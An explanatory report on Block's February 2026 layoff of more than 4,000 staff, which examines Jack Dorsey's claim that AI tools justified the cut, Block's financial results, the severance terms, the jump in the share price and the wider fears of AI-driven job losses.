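# Block's February 2026 job cuts and the dispute over AI's part in them

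## What is Block, and how had its workforce changed before the cuts?

Block, Inc. is an American financial technology company. It owns Square, which small businesses use to take card payments; Cash App, a payments and banking app for consumers; and Afterpay, which lets shoppers pay in instalments. On 26 February 2026 it announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Jack Dorsey, its co-founder and chief executive, said that AI tools now let a much smaller team do more, and people have since argued about how far AI was the reason. Block's workforce had already been shrinking for two years before the announcement.

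### The businesses and how they earn money

Dorsey and James McKelvey founded the company in 2009 as Square. It became Block in December 2021, shortly after announcing the change (Square, 2021), and its merchant business kept the Square name.

Square sells card readers, terminals and shop software to merchants and processes their payments. Its main income is a fee on each sale, usually a percentage. More than 4.5 million merchants processed $250 billion through Square in 2025, according to Block's annual report, the *Form 10-K*. Square also lends to these merchants. It keeps each loan below 20% of the merchant's expected annual card sales and takes a fixed share of every card payment until the loan is repaid. Outside investors buy most of the loans, and Block earns fees for making and managing them.

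Cash App began as a way for friends to send each other money. Most of these transfers are still free, and Block treats them as marketing. Cash App makes its money from other things its 59 million monthly users do. When they pay with a Cash App debit card, Block collects interchange, a small cut of the purchase that goes to the card's issuer. Block also charges for instant transfers to a bank account, and it charges a fixed fee on Cash App Borrow, a short-term loan that the average customer repaid in under four weeks in 2025. Borrow was the main source of Cash App's growth that year.

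Block acquired Afterpay on 31 January 2022. When a shopper buys something through Afterpay, it pays the shop at once, minus a percentage, and collects the money from the shopper in three or four instalments, usually two weeks apart. If the shopper never pays, Afterpay bears the loss. In 2021 Block bought a majority of Tidal, a music streaming service funded by subscriptions, for about $300 million. Block also lets people buy and sell bitcoin in Cash App, offers a bitcoin wallet called Bitkey, and designs bitcoin mining machines through Proto.

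Block also makes goose, open-source software for AI agents. These are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

### Gross profit and adjusted operating income

Revenue is a poor guide to Block's size because of its bitcoin sales. When a Cash App customer buys $100 of bitcoin, Block records $100 of revenue, although it paid almost that much for the bitcoin. In 2025, bitcoin products accounted for 35% of Block's $24.2 billion of revenue but only 4% of its gross profit.

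Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of earning it, such as the bitcoin Block sells and the fees it pays to card networks and banks. Block's gross profit rose 17% from 2024 to 2025, reaching $10.36 billion, while its revenue barely changed because bitcoin sales fell.

Gross profit also has a weakness as a measure for a company that lends more each year, because it leaves out losses from customers who fail to repay. Block records those losses as operating expenses. Losses on loans, instalment purchases and disputed transactions rose by $543 million in 2025, or 68%, to $1.34 billion. The increase equals more than a third of the growth in Block's gross profit. Some of it reflects an accounting change, since Block began keeping Borrow loans on its own books and recording the expected losses when it made each loan.

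Adjusted operating income does count such losses, along with salaries, marketing and other running costs. To calculate it, Block starts with ordinary operating income and adds back items that it regards as outside its normal business, including the declining value of assets it acquired in takeovers, some legal costs, and restructuring charges (the one-off costs of a reorganisation, mostly severance and notice pay). Pay in shares, which came to $1.2 billion in 2025, still counts as a cost. After layoffs, the adjusted figure therefore reflects the saved wages but not the cost of letting people go. Block's adjusted operating income was $351 million in 2023, $1.61 billion in 2024 and $2.08 billion in 2025.

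In 2023 Block combined the two measures in a target it calls the Rule of 40. Its percentage growth in gross profit plus its adjusted operating income as a percentage of gross profit should total at least 40. Dorsey told shareholders that Block would meet the target in 2026. The total was 36.5 for 2024, according to a summary of *Block, Inc. Q4 FY2024 Earnings Call*, and about 36.7 for 2025, based on the company's accounts.

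### Staff and gross profit, 2019 to 2025

Block had 3,835 full-time employees at the end of 2019 and 12,428 at the end of 2022. Its highest year-end count was 12,985, in December 2023 (Block, 2024). By the end of 2025, the count had fallen to 10,205.

| Year | Full-time staff at year end | Gross profit | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,835 | about $1.89 billion | about $490,000 |
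| 2020 | – | about $2.73 billion | – |
| 2021 | about 8,500 | $4.42 billion | about $520,000 |
| 2022 | 12,428 | $5.99 billion | about $480,000 |
| 2023 | 12,985 | about $7.5 billion | about $580,000 |
| 2024 | 11,372 | $8.89 billion | about $780,000 |
| 2025 | 10,205 | $10.36 billion | about $1,015,000 |

The approximate totals are calculated from published growth rates. Gross profit for 2019 and 2020 comes from Block's 2021 figure and the one-year and two-year growth rates it reported. The 2021 headcount is based on the 46% rise during 2022 reported in a summary of *Block, Inc. Q4 FY2022 Earnings Call*. Gross profit for 2023 is calculated from the Rule of 40 result for 2024.

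From 2019 to 2022, Block's staff and gross profit both grew a little more than threefold, so gross profit per employee ended the period about where it began. In 2022, staff grew faster than gross profit, by 46% compared with 36%, with Afterpay adding to both. In the two years after 2023, Block's staff shrank by about a fifth while gross profit rose by nearly two fifths, and gross profit per employee passed $1 million.

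### The cap of 2023 and the cuts of 2024 and 2025

For years, until November 2021, Dorsey ran Twitter as well as Block. Alyssa Henry ran Square until she left in 2023, when Dorsey took it over himself. Block's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2025) lists him as "Square Head" for 2023 and part of 2024, in addition to his usual title, "Block Head", the company's version of chief executive.

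In a letter to shareholders of 2 November 2023, filed with Block's *Current Report* (2023), Dorsey set an absolute cap of 12,000 staff until the business had clearly outgrown the company. "We know the inverse is true today," he wrote. He had imposed a cap once before, a year before the company went public, and thought it had forced people to prioritize better. He also told staff that the company's growth "has far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", a remark that Hays (2024) quoted a year later in *Jack Dorsey’s Block plans more layoffs just days after cuts at Tidal*.

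In 2023, Block's gross profit rose by about a quarter, while its staff grew by less than 5%. Measured by gross profit, staff growth can't fairly be said to have "far outpaced" the business that year or over the whole period since 2019. Costs were a clearer problem, as Block made an operating loss of $279 million in 2023.

In the letter, Dorsey also wrote that Block had exceptional AI talent but "we haven't been using it effectively", and that the work would start with the productivity of engineers across the company.

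Block had about 13,000 employees at the time, so the cap meant losing roughly 1,000. Payments Dive reported that Amrita Ahuja, the finance chief, told analysts the company expected to be smaller by the end of 2024, partly through stricter performance management and merging overlapping teams. Dorsey also ended performance improvement plans, which give struggling employees a formal period to improve.

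Block made its first large cut in January 2024, eliminating about 1,000 jobs, or roughly 8% of its staff. In late October it laid off scores of people at Tidal, including everyone in product management and product marketing. Dorsey told Tidal's staff that the company needed to "build like a startup again". Within days, Hays reported that, according to two employees, Block planned more cuts in November and December at Tidal, its developer platform TBD and elsewhere, though neither could say how many. One employee described Dorsey's return to daily control as "pure chaos". Block's shares were then about 70% below their 2021 high.

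In March 2025 Block cut another 931 people, again about 8%. American Banker's *Block plans another round of layoffs* gives the figures for both large rounds. Headcount fell by 1,613 during 2024 and by 1,167 during 2025, several hundred more than the two rounds removed. The Tidal cuts explain some of the difference. Dismissals for performance and departures that Block chose not to replace probably explain much of the rest.

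Not every part of the company shrank. In the last quarter of 2024, Block began hiring salespeople to visit merchants in person, and by the end of 2025 it had about 150 of them. Spending on sales and marketing rose 15% in 2025, mostly because of advertising and other marketing, while spending on product development, which covers engineers and designers, stayed flat.

### From business units to one functional organisation

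In 2023, Dorsey criticised Block's structure as much as its size. The company then had four business units, serving merchants (Square), consumers (Cash App), musicians (Tidal) and software developers (TBD). Such a unit has its own engineers, designers and managers, who report to its head. This lets each business act independently, but two units can employ separate teams to build much the same thing. Dorsey wrote that the arrangement had created "structural duplication and redundancy", and that Block had begun to move resources back to the centre.

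A functional organisation groups people by the type of work they do. All engineers report to the head of engineering, whichever product they work on, and design and sales are organised the same way. Block adopted this structure in steps. In the last quarter of 2023 it moved Afterpay, whose results it had previously split evenly between Cash App and Square, into Cash App, as the finance team explained in Insider Monkey's *Block, Inc. (NYSE:SQ) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. In 2024 it changed reporting lines across the whole company. One of Hays's sources said that Dorsey wanted engineering and design teams to lead most of the company. Block still reports Square and Cash App as separate segments in its accounts.

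The reorganisation is relevant to headcount because Block had listed merging teams as one way to shrink. In its annual report for 2023, the company gave three ways of staying under the headcount cap: performance management, centralising teams to remove duplication, and narrowing the range of its work. In its report for 2025, which also disclosed the February 2026 cuts, Block listed the same three and added "AI automation" as the first item.

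### The plan of early February 2026

Another round of cuts was under way before the 26 February announcement. On 7 February, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026), in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, reported that Block had been telling hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in the annual performance reviews. People who knew of the plan said anonymously that up to 10% of the workforce was at risk. Ten percent of the year-end headcount was about 1,000 people, close to the size of the cuts in January 2024 and March 2025.

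Block gave no public reason for the plan. Mascarenhas and Mason described it as part of the overhaul that began in 2024 to run the company more efficiently and connect Cash App more closely to Square. They mentioned goose only as one of the newer projects Block was trying to expand, alongside bitcoin mining. American Banker, too, described the layoffs as cost-cutting, and noted that Block had cut jobs early in the year for the third year running.

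Vasundhara Govil, an analyst at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, thought the cuts had probably been part of the three-year outlook that Block gave investors in 2025. In a research note, Govil described them as part of a continuing effort to show "more operating leverage", meaning profit that grows faster than sales, while Block moved money towards areas such as sales and marketing. Block was still hiring at the time, and its website listed 304 open jobs, some in machine learning.

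## What did Dorsey announce, and on what terms?

On 26 February 2026, less than three weeks after the reports of a 10% cut, Dorsey announced a cut about four times as large. He and Block explained it in three documents that day. Dorsey wrote a note to staff, which he posted on X as jack. He also wrote the opening of Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, which the company published with its annual results. Block filed the third document, a *Form 8-K* (2026), with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. American companies must file an 8-K to report events that investors need to know about.

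### How large the cut was

Dorsey told staff and shareholders that Block was shrinking "by nearly half", from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. In the 8-K, Block gave a more accurate figure of "more than 40%". It had 10,205 full-time employees at the end of 2025, so going down to 6,000 would be a cut of 4,205, or 41%. The exact percentage could differ slightly, since some people had probably left after December.

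Block had last employed 6,000 people sometime between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. Its gross profit in 2021 was less than half what it was in 2025, so Dorsey was asking a workforce of roughly the same size to run a much larger business.

Every employee was to learn the same day whether they were staying. Dorsey kept Slack and email open until that evening so that people could say goodbye. He also scheduled a live video session to thank them, for about an hour and a half after the investor call began. He wrote that he would "rather it feel awkward and human than efficient and cold".

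### The argument in the letter

After announcing the cut, Dorsey described 2025 as a strong year. Block's year-over-year gross profit growth rose from 9% in the first quarter to 24% in the fourth. The company also exceeded its Rule of 40 target in the fourth quarter, with a score of 44, but missed it for the full year. In the note to staff, written entirely in lower case, Dorsey said "we're not making this decision because we're in trouble."

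Dorsey added that the results were only beginning to reflect faster product development. But according to the accounts in the same letter, more than two thirds of the growth in quarterly gross profit came from financial solutions, the category that includes Block's loans. That category contributed $384 million of the $561 million increase between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025. Cash App Borrow lent more than three times as much as a year earlier. Faster software work may have helped Block offer loans to more people, but Dorsey gave no evidence that it had.

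Dorsey then stated what he called the "core thesis": "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company." "Intelligence tools" is his phrase for the AI systems that Block builds and uses. He argued that a much smaller team using them could do more work and do it better. He wrote that Block was already seeing this internally and that the tools were improving faster every week. He put no number on the internal gains at this point in the letter, and the AI examples that follow are mostly products for customers, such as a voice system that takes restaurant orders. Block did have one figure for its own staff, which Payment Expert's *AI made us do it* reported as a rise of more than 40% since September in the production code (code for the software customers use) that each engineer shipped.

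Dorsey wrote that most companies were late in seeing the change, and that within a year the majority would reach the same conclusion and restructure similarly. He concluded that Block could act now, "honestly and on our own terms", or wait until it had no choice. On the earnings call he told analysts that he "wanted to get ahead of it", according to Banking Dive.

Dorsey's thesis about AI did not by itself explain the layoffs. If AI tools let each person do more, a growing company could keep everyone and build more products. His case for cutting the staff to 6,000 also depended on a belief that small companies work better than large ones. He came closest to stating it in the note to staff, where he credited the new way of working to the tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams". He also wrote that a smaller company would have room to grow without constantly reacting to market pressures.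 Dorsey had held some version of this belief for years, and had already acted on it by capping headcount in 2023. He did not try to work out how many of the 4,000 job cuts were due to AI and how many to his preference for a smaller company.

Dorsey also wrote to shareholders that Block needed to act urgently because the same shift would have economic effects on the small businesses and consumers who use its products. Block would have to help them through it, he said.

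### Three principles for the smaller company

Dorsey's first operating principle was to put AI at the core of how Block makes decisions, manages risk, builds products and serves customers. He wanted customers to be able to build their own features on top of what Block already offers. A café owner who needed an unusual sales report, for example, might put it together from Square's existing functions without waiting for a Block engineer.

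The second was "extreme focus". Block would build only four things:

- customer capabilities, which presumably means basic services such as taking a payment or making a loan;
- the interfaces through which customers use those services;
- "proactive intelligence", or AI that uses a customer's data to offer help before the customer asks for it;
- an AI model to "fully orchestrate the company's operations".

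Block already had an early example of the third item in Moneybot, a Cash App assistant that suggests questions about the user's finances. In testing, more than 70% of users started with one of its suggestions. The fourth item bears most directly on headcount, because coordinating other people's work is a large part of a manager's job. Dorsey didn't explain in the letter how such a model would work or how much of it existed.

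The last principle was speed. "A company of our new size has no excuse for being slow," Dorsey wrote. He again expected an advantage from being small as well as from AI.

### Why one cut and not several

Dorsey explained the timing in more detail to staff than to shareholders. In the note to staff, he wrote that he could either cut gradually over months or years, as the effects of AI became clearer, or all at once. He argued that repeated rounds of layoffs were "destructive to morale", distracted staff, and made customers and investors lose confidence in a company's leaders. He expected to end up with the same number of people either way, so he preferred to make the cuts in one step.

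Block's employees had already been through large cuts in January 2024 and March 2025. *In a 600-word X post, Jack Dorsey justifies his decision* (2026), a Fast Company article reprinted by QOSHE, reports that the company had also been laying people off in waves in February 2026. Dorsey did not mention those layoffs in his note. His argument makes more sense as a lesson from Block's recent history than as a description of how the company had behaved.

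The case for a single cut also depends on knowing the right final size in advance. A company that cuts in stages can check after each stage whether the tools are doing the work, and stop if they aren't. Dorsey acknowledged some of this risk, writing that Block had reviewed which roles it needed and tested the choices "from multiple angles", but "may have gotten some of them wrong". He said the plan had flexibility to allow for mistakes, but didn't say what that meant in practice.

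Dorsey said AI tools were improving faster every week. If so, Block would presumably keep needing fewer people, and no single cut could be expected to be the last. Block cut jobs again in November 2026, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relayed reporting by Business Insider.

### The reason given in the official filings

Dorsey was unusually direct in linking the cuts to AI. *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*, an Associated Press report (Kurtenbach, 2026), quotes Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management, who contrasted Block with other large employers that had played down the link between AI and their layoffs.

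In the 8-K, Block described the plan's purpose much more generally, saying it was designed to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". This wording doesn't mention AI and would suit almost any reorganisation, but it doesn't contradict the letter. Dorsey's three principles describe an operating model with AI at its centre, and his four things to build are strategic priorities.

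The 8-K mentions AI further down, in a passage about forward-looking statements. US law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over inaccurate forecasts if they warn investors of the risks. The risks Block listed included some related to "the expected benefits of artificial intelligence tools" for its employees, its customers and the pace of its innovation. Block evidently thought that its forecasts depended in part on those tools.

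In its annual report for 2025, Block repeated the sentence about aligning structure with operating model, but added in a separate warning to investors that it expected to rely more on automation and AI tools as part of the plan. It said its ability to operate with fewer people would depend partly on how well the tools worked and whether staff adopted them. The tools might perform worse than expected, or cost more and take longer to introduce. Block also warned that it could lose the knowledge of experienced employees, that remaining staff might have heavier workloads and make more mistakes, and that using AI for some legal, compliance and risk work could weaken its oversight of those areas.

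Block's official explanation therefore included AI, but with a different emphasis. Dorsey told shareholders that AI had already made a smaller team more capable, while in the annual report Block described AI more as something that the smaller company would need in future and that might not perform as needed.

The documents also have different legal standing. Block "filed" the statement of purpose with the regulator as part of the 8-K, but "furnished" the shareholder letter, which it attached as an exhibit. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act allows investors to sue if they traded in reliance on a misleading statement in a filed document. It doesn't cover furnished documents, although general securities fraud laws do. Block therefore made its boldest statements about AI where it faced somewhat less legal risk. This isn't evidence that it doubted Dorsey's argument, since companies routinely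 furnish their quarterly results.

### Severance pay and consultation

Dorsey put the severance terms near the top of his note, before his reasons. Departing employees in the United States would receive:

- 20 weeks' salary, plus one week for each year of service;
- shares that were due to vest by the end of May;
- six months of health cover;
- their work devices;
- $5,000 to spend as they wished.

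Someone with five years at Block would get 25 weeks' pay. Technology companies often pay part of a salary in stock that "vests", meaning that employees come to own it in stages and usually lose any they don't yet own when they leave. Block let departing employees' stock keep vesting for about three more months. The health cover is valuable because Americans often get insurance through their jobs.

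Block's severance pay was generous compared with Oracle's. IBTimes UK's *Oracle vs Microsoft vs Salesforce Severance Packages* (2026) listed Oracle's US terms as four weeks' pay plus an amount based on service. Microsoft capped its package at 39 weeks, while even an employee who had been with Block since 2009 would get only about 37. But Block's 20-week minimum helped recent hires considerably.

Dorsey promised similar support to employees outside the United States, with details that would depend on local rules. He also wrote that the more than 4,000 people included some who were "entering into consultation". In many countries, an employer that plans a large number of redundancies must first discuss them with the employees or their representatives, including whether it can avoid some of them. Some of the people in Dorsey's total had therefore not yet lost their jobs on 26 February, and a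 few might still have kept them. In Britain, for example, consultation on 100 or more redundancies at one establishment must begin at least 45 days before the first dismissal takes effect. When Block cut 931 jobs in March 2025, Dorsey also told staff that it was starting consultation "in countries where required", according to the email in TSG's *Read the email Jack Dorsey sent*.

Block had 2,472 full-time employees outside the United States at the end of 2025, nearly a quarter of its staff. It did not publish a breakdown of the cuts by country, but if it cut jobs at the same rate everywhere, about 1,000 of the people affected were abroad. More than 1,000 of its staff worked in Australia, where Afterpay began, according to a 9News report relayed by QOSHE. A company representative declined to tell 9News how many of them would lose their jobs. ACS's *4,000 jobs cut as Block goes all in on AI*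 quoted a LinkedIn post by Joel Moran, a vice-president of marketing at Afterpay in Australia, who wrote that he had lost his job.

### What the cuts cost

In the 8-K, Block estimated a restructuring charge of $450 million to $500 million. That comes to between $107,000 and $119,000 for each of the 4,205 posts. The charge included severance, notice pay, benefits and the vesting of shares. Share vesting counts as an expense but uses no cash. Block expected to record most of the charge in the first quarter of 2026 and to largely complete the cuts by the end of June.

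In its quarterly report in May, Block (2026) put the charge at $495.3 million, near the top of that range. The total included $100.3 million for shares and came to about $118,000 per job cut. About 71% of it was for engineers, designers and others in product development. At the end of March, Block still owed $327 million in severance and other termination benefits.

Block expected the plan to save $800 million to $900 million a year in employee pay and intended to spend some of that elsewhere in the company. Not counting that spending, the savings would cover the cost of the layoffs in about seven months.

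## Why did the share price jump?

Block's shares rose 16.8% on the first trading day after it announced the job cuts, while the American stock market fell slightly. Block had published its annual results and a much higher profit forecast at the same time. The forecast alone can account for most of the rise, though some news reports treated the jump as a bet on AI.

### The move in February

Block's shares rose 5% in regular trading on Thursday 26 February and closed at $54.53, before the company released its news. Kurtenbach reported that they reached nearly $69 in after-hours trading, when fewer people trade and prices swing more. By Friday's close they had lost some of that gain and stood at $63.70, $9.17 above Thursday's close, according to Ballesteros (2026) in *Block Inc. (XYZ) Skyrockets 16.8% as Firm Lets Go of 4K Employees*.

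Block had 599.1 million shares outstanding on 20 February, according to its annual report. The rise therefore increased the company's market value by about $5.5 billion, from $32.7 billion to $38.2 billion. At the after-hours peak, the gain would have been closer to $8.7 billion.

Block's share price was low before the jump. The shares closed at $55.97 on 6 February, down about 13% since the start of the year, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* in The Block, a cryptocurrency news site unconnected to the company. Friday's jump roughly reversed that loss. The closing price was within a few cents of $63.84, the average price Block paid to buy back its own shares in December.

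### Results and forecasts released with the cuts

Block's fourth-quarter gross profit rose 24%, beating the company's own forecast, but its other headline figures were close to what analysts expected. Adjusted earnings per share, or profit per share excluding restructuring charges and some other items, were 65 cents. Analysts had expected 64 cents, and revenue fell slightly short of their estimates, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026).

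The outlook for 2026 changed much more. Block (2025) had given its first forecasts for the year at an investor day in November 2025. In the February letter, it raised its forecasts for gross profit, adjusted operating income and adjusted earnings per share.

| Forecast for 2026 | November 2025 | February 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $11.98 billion | $12.20 billion | $0.22 billion (2%) |
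| Adjusted operating income | $2.70 billion | $3.20 billion | $0.50 billion (19%) |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $3.20 | $3.66 | $0.46 (14%) |

Most of the extra gross profit in the 2026 forecast came from a better end to 2025 than Block had expected. The November forecast assumed growth of 17%, which implies that Block expected about $10.24 billion of gross profit in 2025. It made $10.36 billion. Growth of 17% from that higher base would give about $12.12 billion, so only about $80 million of the increase reflects faster growth in 2026.

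The forecast for adjusted operating income rose by more than twice as much as the forecast for gross profit. Even if Block turned every extra dollar of gross profit into operating income, it would still need to spend at least $280 million less than it had planned in November to meet the new forecast.

These profit forecasts all exclude the restructuring charge, which would offset nearly all of the $500 million improvement in 2026. Most of the benefit to shareholders would therefore come in 2027 or later.

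### How much of the increase came from lower payroll

Block estimated that the cuts would save $800 million to $900 million a year in employee pay, but only part of that would come in 2026. In published remarks, finance chief Amrita Ahuja told analysts to expect a modest benefit in the first quarter, a larger one in the second and the full effect in the second half. If Block saved half of the full quarterly amount in the second quarter and all of it in each later quarter, it would save roughly $500 million to $560 million in 2026, at least as much as the whole increase in forecast adjusted operating income.

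Investors could have worked out a similar annual figure on the day. When news of the smaller cut emerged in early February, David Koning, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, estimated that cutting 1,100 to 1,150 jobs would save Block up to $235 million a year, Payments Dive reported. That is a little over $200,000 per job. At the same rate, cutting 4,205 jobs would save $860 million to $900 million a year.

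The November forecast may already have included some job cuts, as Vasundhara Govil of Keefe, Bruyette & Woods believed. If it included about 1,000, the other 3,200 or so would save $380 million to $430 million in 2026, still more than three quarters of the increase.

Payroll savings and the increase in gross profit total more than $500 million under either assumption. Block intended to spend the difference. Ahuja said the new forecast reflected both a smaller cost base and planned investments, and she expected marketing spending and loan losses to grow.

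### Why the rise doesn't show that investors believed Dorsey

Block's share price rose almost in line with its profit forecast. Before the announcement, the shares cost 17.0 times the earnings per share that Block had forecast for 2026, and after Friday's close they cost 17.4 times the new forecast. Investors usually pay more for each dollar of expected profit when they expect fast growth in later years, so the ratio would probably have risen further if they had concluded that AI had transformed Block's long-term prospects.

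The savings would also be larger in 2027, the first full year without the departed staff. After tax at the mid-20s percent rate Ahuja expected, Block would keep roughly $600 million to $675 million a year. At 17 times earnings, a permanent saving of that size would be worth $10 billion to $11.5 billion, about double the rise in Block's market value. Perhaps investors expected Block to spend much of the money, or had already allowed for some cuts. They may also have doubted that the company could run well with so few people. It isn't possible to tell from the share price which of these mattered most.

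A dollar of saved salary adds the same amount to profit whatever the reason for the layoff, so investors who thought Block had too many employees had as much reason to buy the shares as those who agreed with Dorsey about AI. Both groups had to believe that about 6,000 people could keep the business growing, but the first group could believe this without crediting AI.

Journalists disagreed about why investors drove up the share price. In *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, Angelo (2026) wrote that investors were betting on productivity gains from AI, while Ballesteros credited the restructuring more generally. Kurtenbach cited analysts who thought investors were responding to the promise of higher profitability and efficiency.

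The rest of the market offers some support for the AI reading. That Friday the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.4% as investors sold businesses that they feared AI would harm, according to an Associated Press report in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. stocks sink and oil prices rise* (2026). The software company Salesforce lost 2.3%. Investors may have expected Block to benefit from AI instead. But Block also raised its forecast for operating income by almost a fifth, which would lift a company's shares on most days, so its rise in a falling market is weak evidence.

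### What analysts made of it

Most of the analysts whose notes reached the press liked the effect on profits, and several worried about what would follow. American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* collected three of their responses. William Blair, an investment bank, thought the rally showed the market approved of Block's attempt to become "more focused, nimble, and profitable". It also pointed out that Block's shares had done poorly over the previous year. They were valued about the same as those of the payment companies Fiserv, Global Payments and PayPal, although Block's gross profit was growing roughly three times as fast as its peers'. On that view, the shares were already cheap, and any good news might have lifted them.

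Keefe, Bruyette & Woods expected profit margins to widen sooner than it had thought, with money left over to invest in growth. It said AI tools had brought some early benefits to product development, but warned that "execution risk cannot be dismissed", meaning that Block might struggle to carry out its plans with so few people.

TD Cowen expected financial projections to go up first, and then investors to ask how Block could operate with little more than half its workforce. After that, the bank expected implications for businesses that depend on commerce. American Banker did not report the bank's reasoning, but Block earns much of its money when people spend, so widespread layoffs elsewhere could hurt the company.

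James Faucette of Morgan Stanley was more optimistic than Block. He raised his estimate of adjusted earnings for 2026 from $3.19 a share to $3.81 and set a target price of $93, according to Circlo, a small finance site. The reasons Circlo quoted were better products and more flexible pricing, which Faucette thought had opened new markets to Block.

Brett Horn of the research firm Morningstar was more doubtful. He noted the faster growth and wider margins but called the long-term effect of "dramatically reducing staff and betting on AI productivity gains" uncertain (Estrada, 2026, *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job*). The cuts did not change his estimate of a fair price, $83 a share. That was 30% above Friday's close, so he considered Block undervalued.

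### How investors usually respond to layoffs

Share prices don't normally jump when companies announce layoffs. *The Changing Relationship between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices* (Farber and Hallock, 2009) examined more than 4,000 job-cut announcements by large American firms between 1970 and 1999. Shares tended to fall slightly, though the response became less negative over the period. One explanation the paper considered is that layoffs meant to improve efficiency had become more common relative to those forced by weak demand.

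Investors often learn from a layoff that a company's sales are worse than they had thought. Block announced its cut alongside accelerating growth and a higher forecast, so investors had little reason to draw that conclusion, which helps to explain why the share price rose. The cut was also unusually large relative to the company's size, so it could affect profits far more than a typical round of layoffs.

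It is harder to tell whether the mention of AI raised the price further. A fair test would compare companies that blamed AI for their layoffs with similar companies that made equally large cuts and gave other reasons. Block's own history provides only weak evidence. On 7 February, Bloomberg reported the planned cut of up to 10%, which Block had not attributed to AI. By the close on 26 February, the shares were about 3% lower than before that report. But the earlier plan was a quarter of the size and came with no new profit forecast, and other news moved the shares in those three weeks.

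### The share price after February

The shares kept most of the February gain and later added to it. They closed at $69.92 on 8 June, according to FinancialContent's *Block, Inc. Class A Common Stock (NYSE:XYZ) Stock Quote*. By then Block had again raised its forecast for 2026 gross profit growth, to 19% (Block, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Change since 26 February |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | $54.53 | – |
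| 27 February | $63.70 | +17% |
| 8 June | $69.92 | +28% |
| 4 November | $87.63 | +61% |
| 19 November (during trading) | $77.48 | +42% |

Block reported third-quarter results on the evening of 3 November, and the next day its shares rose 15% to $87.63, nearly matching February's jump. *Block Surges 16% on Earnings Beat and Raised Outlook* (Moadel, 2026) attributed the rise to profits above analysts' expectations and to higher forecasts. Investors bought even though Block had also disclosed a provisional agreement to pay $764 million to settle charges brought by the US Department of Justice. Lower payroll had helped to produce those profits, so the November rise was partly a delayed effect of the February cuts. By then, however, investors were responding to actual results as well as a plan.

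Other payment companies gained much less that day. In the afternoon, PayPal and SoFi, an online lender and bank, were each up 4%, while Block was up 16%. Moadel linked the gap with PayPal to PayPal's slower growth. The value of payments through PayPal had risen 6% in the third quarter, compared with 14% at Square.

Block also did better than the wider market over the longer period. Its shares gained 38% from the close on 27 February, after the jump, to 4 November. The S&P 500 gained about 12% from the same day's close to early November, based on the level of 7,711.90 shown with Moadel's article.

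Investors were also paying more for each dollar of expected profit. At $87.63, the shares cost about 21 times the adjusted earnings of $4.15 per share that Block now forecast for 2026, up from about 17 times in February. Some of that increase is normal, because by November investors are usually looking to the next year's profits, and Block had just given its first forecast for 2027.

The shares then fell while the price of bitcoin, which Block both sells and owns, was also falling. On 19 November they traded at $77.48, according to AktienCheck's *Block Aktie*, about 12% below their level on 4 November but 22% above their close on the day of the February jump.

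## Why did the news feed fears of mass job losses from AI?

Block announced its cuts after a month of warnings about AI and office jobs. Four days earlier, a small research firm had published a widely read scenario in which companies lay people off because of AI, profits and share prices rise, and the economy then slumps. Block's news looked like the start of that scenario. The company cut staff, named AI as the reason and raised its profit forecast, and its shares jumped the next day.

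### The warnings and the fall in software shares

Executives had been predicting large job losses for about a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Jim Farley of Ford said it would halve the number of white-collar jobs in the United States (Angelo, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*).

Fears about AI also reached the stock market early in 2026. On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released plugins that adapt Claude Cowork, its AI assistant for office work, to fields such as law and finance. The following Tuesday, Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15%, according to Zahn's *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026). By Wednesday 4 February, an index of large American software and services companies had fallen for six sessions in a row and lost about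 $830 billion in value, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). The fall therefore began on 28 January, two days before the plugins came out, though they probably made it worse. Investors mainly feared that customers would stop paying for software, which is different from fearing mass unemployment.

On 10 February, Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools, posted an essay on X. X counted 73 million views within two days, though *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) called its count "not-always-reliable". A shortened version of the essay, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic. Shumer wrote that he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to a finished program. He expected lawyers, accountants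 and many others to have the same experience soon, and thought retraining would not save them because AI would also be improving at whatever they retrained for.

Shumer's main evidence was his own work in software, where an AI agent can check its results. In his example, the agent opened an app and clicked through it until everything worked. Nobody can test a contract or a medical opinion that way. Shumer also accepted that regulation and legal liability would slow the change in some professions. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed with him that AI could do long, complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

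The next day, the Financial Times published an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division. Futurism quoted his forecast for lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff: "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. The forecast was about tasks, and a job usually combines many of them. An accountant whose software does the bookkeeping might lose the job or spend the time advising clients. Reporters often dropped the distinction between tasks and jobs. Angelo, for example, described the forecast in his later article on Block as a warning of "widespread job displacement".

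By 17 February, Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, had written in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (2026) that fears about AI were driving financial markets even though economic data were moving in the opposite direction.

### Citrini Research's slump scenario

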